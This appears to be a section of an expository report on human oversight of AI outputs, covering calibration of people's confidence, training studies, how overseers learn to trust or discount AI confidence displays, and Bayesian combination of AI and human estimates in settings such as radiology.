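The parameter α describes how extreme the judgements are. At 1, the person's certainty is about right. Above 1, they are too cautious. Below 1, they are over-extreme, with probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than their knowledge warrants, and at 0 their judgements contain no information. The radiologist in the example has an α of 0.5. Raising odds to the power 0.5 means taking the square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, which is 75 percent.

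The parameter β describes a one-sided bias. When β is positive, the person's probabilities are too low across the whole range, and when it is negative, they are too high. If α is 1 and β is 0.7, the real odds are about double the stated ones, so a stated probability of 20 percent (1 to 4) corresponds to a real one of about 33 percent (2 to 4). A radiologist who is used to drafts that are nearly always sound might underestimate the chance of a fault in this way after a software update introduces new ones.

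An overseer whose judgements are too extreme should be less certain both when they think a draft is right and when they think it is wrong, while one with a positive β should be more suspicious of every draft.

### How many judgements it takes

Ten judgements can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to assess a person's calibration. The radiologist was right about three of the four drafts marked 90 percent. A perfectly calibrated person would get three or fewer right about 34 percent of the time by chance. With only four drafts, the share with faults can be 75 or 100 percent but not 90, so even a perfectly calibrated person would appear to be at least 10 points off.

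If the same pattern held over 100 judgements, 30 of the 40 drafts marked 90 percent would be faulty. A perfectly calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 200 tries. Hegeman and colleagues say that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements. The linear-in-log-odds model uses the data better than bins do because it fits two numbers to all the judgements at once, but a very short test still provides too little data.

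This is a practical problem for oversight because someone has to establish the truth about every draft in the test, and when only 5 percent of drafts are faulty, 100 drafts will contain about five faults. A hospital could assemble a practice set with more faults, but the radiologist's β on that set might differ from their β on the ward, where faults are much rarer.

### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

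A radiologist who judges 80 percent of drafts correctly and says "80 percent sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help anyone choose which drafts need a second look. The program that marked every report "5 percent" had the same problem. To help with that choice, the radiologist has to be more confident when right than when wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

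Calibration is hard to measure fairly, because people who are good at a task also find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, can correct for this. The first step is to calculate the sensitivity index, d', which measures how well someone tells faulty drafts from sound ones. Researchers convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a standard bell curve, then subtract the false-alarm position from the hit position. A radiologist who flags 80 percent of faulty drafts (the hit rate) and 20 percent of sound ones (the false-alarm rate) has a d' of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7.

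Researchers then measure how well the radiologist's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d' is the d' that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the same separation. If meta-d' is also 1.7, the ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the judgements. If it is 0.85, the ratings capture only half of the d'. For the radiologist who always says "80 percent sure", it is zero.

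Two radiologists can be equally good at finding faults but differ in how well they know when to ask for help. More practice with scans might raise d' without improving the ratio of meta-d' to d'. Estimating meta-d' takes many judgements because it depends on how confident people are when they are wrong, and good overseers make few mistakes.

### Whether training works

Some experts are well calibrated without taking a course. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) gives weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as examples, who all find out quickly whether they were right. Studies of doctors and company executives have often found them overconfident.

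Some overseers, however, may be well calibrated or even underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 real forecasts by an intelligence unit and found high discrimination and calibration. According to Kelly and Mandel, the analysts' errors in that line of research were mostly underconfidence, which was worst where accountability pressure was probably high. Overseers who are held accountable for missed faults may feel similar pressure.

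Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and had six video modules with repeated quizzes. After each quiz, analysts saw the right answers and how their confidence compared with their results. They also learned two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", they imagined choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and spinning a wheel that gave them the same prize with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they preferred the wheel, their confidence was too high. In the "premortem", they assumed their answer was wrong and explained why.

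Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also gave 20 ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. At the start they were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false answers. The course improved their calibration on the ranges but made them more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Averaged over both tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 21 percentage points to 1, but this average is misleading because overconfidence on the ranges offset underconfidence on the true-or-false questions.

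Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made analysts less confident and did not make them better at monitoring their own judgement. Consistent with this, the analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have had other causes. Still, an organisation that tests its overseers on only one kind of question could be misled. If those questions make people overconfident, a course that just lowers confidence will appear to work.

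Forecasting tournaments have produced more encouraging results. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, thousands of people predicted world events over three years, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Kelly and Mandel report that training with performance feedback was associated with less overconfidence in that tournament. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks, and less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The researchers urge caution because the effect was small and no earlier study had found anything similar.

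Telling people whether they were right is the simplest form of calibration training, but it often isn't enough. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities was larger. One group saw the right answer after each judgement and their percentage correct at the end of each block. Another group also received a score that rewarded well-judged confidence and were told whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve either.

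Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found the opposite. People who learned the actual inflation rate after each forecast became less overconfident, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. The type of task may explain the difference. Last year's inflation helps predict this year's, while learning that Tokyo is larger than New York is little help in judging the next pair of cities. If so, outcome feedback should help most where an AI system repeatedly makes the same kinds of errors.

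### How self-confidence drifts towards the AI's

Working with an AI that displays its confidence can also change an overseer's calibration, even without training. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made income predictions like those in the study by Ma and colleagues. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its average confidence was also 80 percent. On their own, participants were right 64 percent of the time.

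When people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence level of 80 percent, and it stayed closer to that level after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same shift narrowed the gap. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had disappeared by the second stage.

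The drift was just as strong among people who only watched the AI decide, a role close to that of many overseers. It was weaker when people were told whether each answer was right, and their confidence in the last stage was then not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice could account for some of the change. Li and colleagues argue against this because accuracy stayed flat and people's confidence moved both up and down. But confidence could also move in both directions without the AI's influence, because very high and very low scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again.

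### The blood-cell experiment

If people adopt an AI's level of confidence, a cautious AI might make overconfident people better calibrated. Hegeman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 300 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and having too many of them is a sign of cancer. Participants knew that half the cells were blasts.

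Participants first studied 40 labelled examples. In phase 1 they judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one. In phase 2 they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction each time instead of the true answer. In phase 3 they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, and the analysis used only the 120 they had not seen before. A better Brier score in phase 3 gave them a better chance of winning a $4 bonus.

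All three groups of participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94 percent of the time. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because the AI had learned from averaged human judgements. These probabilities had a reliability error of 0.036. The second group saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected with the linear-in-log-odds model, which reduced the error to 0.005. More than 80 percent of the corrected probabilities were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. The third group saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

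The table shows how people did in phases 1 and 3. Lower scores are better for reliability, and higher scores are better for resolution and accuracy.

| What people saw in phase 2 | Reliability | α | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
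| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its reliability error fell by about a third, clearly more than in the other two groups, and its expected calibration error fell from about 21 percentage points to 16. Based on the estimates of α, and ignoring the small one-sided bias, when a typical participant in this group said "90 percent", the cell was a blast about 65 percent of the time in phase 1 and about 77 percent in phase 3. These participants' probabilities were therefore still too extreme in phase 3, but much less so than in phase 1.

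This group didn't get clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart. Its resolution rose a little, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three. To check whether people had learned which cells deserved more confidence, Hegeman and colleagues used the linear-in-log-odds model to correct each person's general over- or under-extremity, which would cancel out any overall drop in certainty. The corrected judgements were barely more informative in phase 3 than in phase 1, and no group stood out. This check, which was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs, suggests that people learned to be less certain in general but did not learn which cells were hard.

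The drift that Li and colleagues found would explain this. The novices were right about 70 percent of the time, so an AI that expressed the certainty of a 94 percent accurate system was a poor guide for their own confidence. The cautious AI's expressed certainty was closer to what their performance justified. An underconfident overseer might well learn the wrong lesson from the same cautious AI. The benefit also resembles that of the intelligence analysts' course, a general drop in confidence that helps only overconfident people.

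The experiment took about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts. It used one AI, one visual task and novices, and experienced pathologists might respond differently. Even so, it produced an improvement that many feedback experiments had not, and participants only looked at the AI's numbers after making their own judgements.

People learned better from an adjusted display of the AI's uncertainty than from the most accurate one. This complicates oversight, because a radiologist deciding about a real patient needs a probability that matches the program's actual record. Hegeman and colleagues say their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. They propose keeping the accurate figure available and labelling any version adjusted for teaching. A hospital could, for instance, use cautious probabilities in practice sessions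 and accurate ones on the ward.

### Whether better self-knowledge improves reliance

Better calibration is worth the effort only if it helps people decide when to follow the AI. Hegeman and colleagues cite work by Caplin and others in which better-calibrated people gained more from AI assistance. Ma and colleagues tried to produce this kind of gain by improving people's calibration first.

A first experiment compared three methods of improving calibration in 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to say what might make their answers wrong, another could bet coins on their answers, and a third first made 20 predictions with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Thinking of reasons to be wrong improved calibration but was tiring. Feedback also improved it, and people minded it less. Betting had no clear effect. A comparison group with no help was the worst calibrated,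 yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. Overseers are therefore unlikely to notice on their own that they need this kind of training.

Ma and colleagues then gave the feedback session to about half of 117 new participants before they worked with an AI. Those who had the session rejected correct AI advice less often and made more accurate final decisions, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. Some of the benefit may have come from practice, since they made 20 extra predictions and saw the correct answers, and they were already more accurate than the other participants before seeing the AI's advice. Their answers at that point were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI.

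The session also changed how people settled disagreements with the AI. They more often went with whichever side was more confident, themselves or the AI. This worked well when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. When it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, they made more errors than people who had not had the session. Even a well-calibrated AI will sometimes be confidently wrong, so an overseer who knows their own accuracy still needs a way to judge when to defer to a more confident AI.

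## Judging how far to trust the AI's stated confidence

To decide whether to defer to a confident AI, an overseer needs to know how often the AI is right when it is that confident. A single output can't show this, so the overseer has to learn it from the AI's track record or guess it from how the output sounds.

A language model's confidence is hard to judge because it comes in several forms that may not agree. The model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but users rarely see these probabilities. It can also state a percentage when asked. Its tone may be assertive even when the hidden probability is low.

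### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models assign to their own answers with the impression readers get from the text. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, gave GPT-4o trivia questions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. Then 122 people, who did not see these probabilities, read the answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

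The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy and how well people's estimates of its accuracy do. People's estimates were much worse than the model's probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. With GPT-3.5, they were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

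The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. This share is called the AUC, and guessing gives 50 percent.

| Model | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
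| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the people reading the answers. The calibration gap is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. That can't explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change their order.

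In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People trusted the hedged answers less, as they should. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. But the long explanations didn't help them pick out the wrong answers, since their AUC was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with bare statements, which is no real difference. An overseer who feels reassured by a thorough-looking explanation may be responding mainly to its length.

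The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the model's actual probabilities. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit the probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed, but this was a simulation, and nobody used a system that matched its hedges to its probabilities.

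Matched wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate either. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. Noticing doubtful answers would still help an overseer who can pass them to a specialist.

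### What newer models' confidence is worth

These models are old, and newer ones vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to answer 200 four-option questions and give a probability that each answer was right. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recently released models in the study, had the worst score, 0.367.

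A good Brier score doesn't mean an overseer can take the percentages literally, because the score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so someone who took its numbers at face value would recheck more answers than necessary. Overconfidence is more common. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested on software developers' questions, but accuracy rose with stated confidence, so developers could still use the numbers to decide which answers to check first.

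Higher stated confidence isn't always a sign that an answer is more likely to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on judging authors' ages, five of six frontier models stated confidence that was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high number was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. An overseer who has learned how to interpret one model's confidence on one task can't assume that the same interpretation will hold for another model or task.

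Some of a model's overconfidence depends on how the system asks for its confidence score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence, so an organisation could do this when it collects confidence scores.

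Overseers also have to know what a confidence percentage refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted the percentage in several incompatible ways. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

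Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 American chatbot users one example conversation each, some of which included a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These had small effects on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Because each person saw only one example, the study can't show what people would learn from using the same system for months.

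### Learning from experience

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. They recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They immediately found out whether their judgement was correct, and earned one cent if it was.

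Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its correctness. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence. The typical values below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
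|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard signal. They accepted 62 percent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19 percent in the last ten.

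The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44 percent of people didn't get above 60 percent accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups. The study on authors' ages found something similar to a reversed signal in real models, and so did Duan and colleagues with GPT-4o's hedges on school maths.

### The learning rule, step by step

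Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with two quantities that change from trial to trial. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI whatever confidence it displays. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how strongly their trust rises with the displayed confidence. Someone who ignores the display has a w of zero, and someone who has learned that high confidence is a bad sign has a negative w. Each trial then works like this:

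1. The person converts the AI's displayed confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, that the AI is right. The conversion uses the same kind of straight line in log-odds as the calibration model in the previous section: log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c).
2. The person learns the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v.
3. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times the prediction error.
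4. Confidence sensitivity changes by another learning rate times the prediction error times log-odds(c).

At the start, the average participant had a baseline trust (b) of about 0.60 and a sensitivity (w) of about 0.69. When the AI displays 80 percent, this person estimates an 83 percent chance that it is right. If the AI is wrong, the prediction error is −0.83. With both learning rates at 0.1, baseline trust then falls to 0.52 and sensitivity to 0.58, so the next time the AI displays 80 percent, the person's estimate will be 79 percent.

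The last term in step 4 makes the update depend on how confident the AI was. A wrong answer given with 80 percent confidence lowers w because the high confidence was misleading, while one given with 20 percent confidence raises w because the low confidence was justified. At 50 percent the log-odds are zero, so only baseline trust changes.

The model also allows different learning rates after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted their baseline trust faster after it was wrong (a learning rate of 0.46) than after it was right (0.29). Overall, the model's predictions matched 75 percent of people's judgements.

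In the reversed group, the learners' sensitivity ended at about −2.15, while the non-learners' ended near zero. The non-learners had largely stopped using the confidence display, which is better than continuing to believe it. In the model, the difference comes from the non-learners updating w much more slowly. This explanation is partly circular, because Li and Steyvers had sorted people by how well they learned. But both groups updated their baseline trust at similar rates, so the problem is specific to w.

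### When nobody reveals the right answer

This learning depended on immediate feedback. Under the learning rule, someone who never finds out the outcome has no prediction error, so neither quantity changes. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

A radiologist who releases a draft may hear about an error weeks later or not at all. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the experiment, where participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. A radiologist who rereads only the low-confidence drafts will rarely discover the confident errors, which are the ones that would reveal overconfidence. To avoid this, a hospital could have someone check a random sample of drafts, including confident ones, and show the radiologists the results.

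The experiment was also easier than real oversight because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Someone who used it ideally would have been correct 97 percent of the time. Even "standard" confidence was not calibrated in the usual sense, because answers displayed at 60 percent were right about 96 percent of the time. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' hidden probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, compared with more than 99 percent here. With a noisier signal, overseers would need many more cases to learn the same lesson, and they might have to relearn it whenever the supplier updates the model.

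### Whether displays of uncertainty help people catch errors

An organisation that can't give its overseers much feedback may try to show them the AI's uncertainty more clearly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, who each judged an AI's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each (the relation-level display). A third saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shading where the model was less certain (the token-level display; a token is a word or part of one). A comparison group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

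None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. The comparison group was right 66 percent of the time, and the others between 62 and 65 percent, which is no significant difference. The displays did change how people worked:

- Word shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent in the comparison group. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers.
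- The argument diagram made people check less. They searched the web on about 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the comparison group, and were less confident in their own answers.
- The whole-answer score also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but did not significantly change how often they agreed or checked.

The study can't fully separate the effect of a display's format from the quality of its numbers. The shading used the model's word-by-word probabilities, while the other displays used percentages the model gave when asked. A word's probability can be low just because several other words would have fit equally well, so dark shading doesn't always mark a doubtful fact. The researchers also kept answers where the model was confidently wrong, as real models often are, and no format could have warned people about those. Other research on highlighting is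 mixed too. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one lab study in which highlighting helped people catch errors, and another in which it reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

Many systems offer an explanation instead of a number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two using visual puzzles that asked people to find the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Each group had 20 people, so each saw 80 wrong answers in total. People who saw the AI's probability for each option rejected its wrong answer and found the correct one in 30 of the 80 cases (37.5 percent), compared with 13 of 80 (16.2 percent) for people who saw a written explanation. The difference across all four groups that had AI help was not statistically significant (p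 = 0.055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI models, so the format may not be the only cause of the gap.

Logic questions from the American law school admission test produced the opposite result. People who saw GPT-5's explanations recovered from 47.5 percent of its errors and got 72.5 percent of the questions right. Those who saw its probabilities recovered from 35 percent and got 47 percent right. One plausible reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. If so, explanations help overseers when they can check them.

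When they can't, they may still find it convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers of which half were wrong. The paper's figures imply the following acceptance rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
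|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues overstate the evidence that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw the two-sided explanation. But the two-sided explanation was the only one that lowered acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when missing an error would do serious harm. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain.

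Evidence that people can inspect may help more. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

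### Why the AI's discrimination matters separately

Suppliers often calibrate an AI so that its stated confidence better matches how often it is right, but this alone may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity based on rain forecasts, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Calibration reduced the average error in the AI's probabilities from 9 percentage points to 1 for rain and from 6 to 1 for loans, but people's decisions followed the calibrated probabilities no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. Their decisions followed the probabilities more closely when the researchers exaggerated them, for example by displaying 80 percent as 90, to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. But following an AI more closely doesn't necessarily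 lead to better decisions, and an overseer who compared the exaggerated figures with the AI's record would find them wrong.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A supplier can relabel the confidence levels to match how often the AI has been right, or an overseer with enough feedback can learn to correct for them. Neither correction will separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

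*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses a term from psychology, metacognitive sensitivity, for how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI with higher sensitivity can be the better assistant even if it is less accurate. Suppose an overseer working alone is right 55 percent of the time. One AI is right 66 percent of the time but equally confident in every answer, so the overseer does best by always following it, which gives 66 percent. Another AI is right only 55 percent of the time, but its confidence perfectly reveals which answers are right. The overseer can follow it on those answers and use their own judgement on the other 45 percent. If they are right on 55 percent of these as well, their total accuracy is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80 percent.

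Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who guessed the most common colour among moving dots. In each trial, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then were shown the correct one. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
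| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

Among the AIs with the same accuracy, better discrimination led to better final decisions. The 55 percent accurate AI with excellent discrimination also helped people significantly more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had an AUC of 89 percent or less. An organisation that chooses a system by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that helps its overseers less. But people learned the truth after every answer, as in the 50-trial experiment, so they had a good chance to discover how informative the AI's confidence was.

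The benefit also depends on the overseer knowing something about the subject. In Li and Steyvers's calculations, someone whose own judgement is no better than chance should always follow the AI, so how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones makes no difference to their accuracy. This fits the earlier result with matched wording, where people became better at recognising doubtful answers but had no better answers to replace them with.

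## Combining the AI's estimate with one's own evidence and deciding

An overseer who knows something about the subject can often do better by combining their own estimate with the AI's than by following the AI or ignoring it. They then have to decide how to act on the combined estimate. Both steps have a correct method, which gives researchers a standard to compare people against.

### Adding up the evidence

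Suppose faulty and sound outputs are equally common. An AI checker gives one output an 80 percent chance of being faulty, and the overseer, after reading it, thinks 70 percent. If the two relied on different evidence, the combined estimate should be above 80 percent, rather than the average of 75, because both sets of evidence point to a fault.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The AI's 80 percent is 4 to 1, and the overseer's 70 percent is 7 to 3. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the output is faulty than if it is sound. When the prior odds are even, each source's likelihood ratio equals its stated odds. Bayes' rule then multiplies everything together: 1 × 4 × 7/3 = 9.3 to 1, or about 90 percent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

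log-odds(faulty) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + log(likelihood ratio of the overseer's evidence)

Here that is 0 + 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23, which again corresponds to 90 percent. The AI's evidence contributes about 1.6 times as much to the sum as the overseer's.

Poor calibration changes how much weight the AI's estimate should get. If its record shows that its log-odds should be halved (an α of 0.5 in the calibration model), its odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1 and the combined figure drops to 82 percent. Both estimates already include the base rate, which should count only once, so when the prior odds aren't even, the overseer multiplies the two stated odds and divides by the prior odds. If only 5 percent of outputs were faulty, independent estimates of 80 and 70 percent would combine to more than 99 percent, because it takes strong evidence to get from 5 percent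 to either figure.

All this assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the output is faulty, one source's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. Often they overlap. If the overseer noticed only what the AI had already taken into account, their opinion adds nothing and the answer stays at 80 percent. If the AI used only part of what the overseer used, and the overseer weighed it correctly, the answer is 70 percent.

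### From a probability to a decision

Rejecting an output is the better choice when the expected cost of passing it is higher. With p for the probability of a fault, that means:

p × cost of passing a faulty output > (1 − p) × cost of rejecting a sound one

The overseer should reject an output when the odds that it is faulty, p / (1 − p), exceed the harm of rejecting a sound output divided by the harm of passing a faulty one.

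Suppose the AI translates routine office emails. Rejecting a good translation means paying a translator unnecessarily, which is six times as bad as the confusion caused by accepting a bad one. Rejecting a translation is then worthwhile only if the odds that it is bad exceed 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent.

| How the evidence overlaps | Odds of a fault | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
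| No overlap | 9.3 to 1 | 90% | Reject |
| The AI used everything the overseer used | 4 to 1 | 80% | Pass |
| The overseer used everything the AI used | 7 to 3 | 70% | Pass |

The stated probabilities and the costs are the same in every row, so an overseer who misjudges the overlap will make the wrong decision even with correct arithmetic. When the overlap is partial, the overseer's evidence must multiply the AI's odds by at least 1.5 to reach the threshold, so a little under half of that evidence, measured in log-odds, must be new.

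### The radiology experiment

The most detailed study of how experts combine an AI's estimate with their own evidence is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2023 and was last revised in August 2026. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. They always saw the X-ray and, in a two-by-two design, also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible condition, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

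The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition and had no access to the clinical history. Before starting, radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

In this study, "correct" means agreeing with an expert panel. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition and counted it as present if their average was above 50 percent. The main results held under several other versions of this standard, but a radiologist who was right when the panel was wrong would still be counted as mistaken.

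The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it was 85 percent. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 88 percent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The AI did influence them, since the typical gap between their probabilities and its predictions shrank by 18 percent. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

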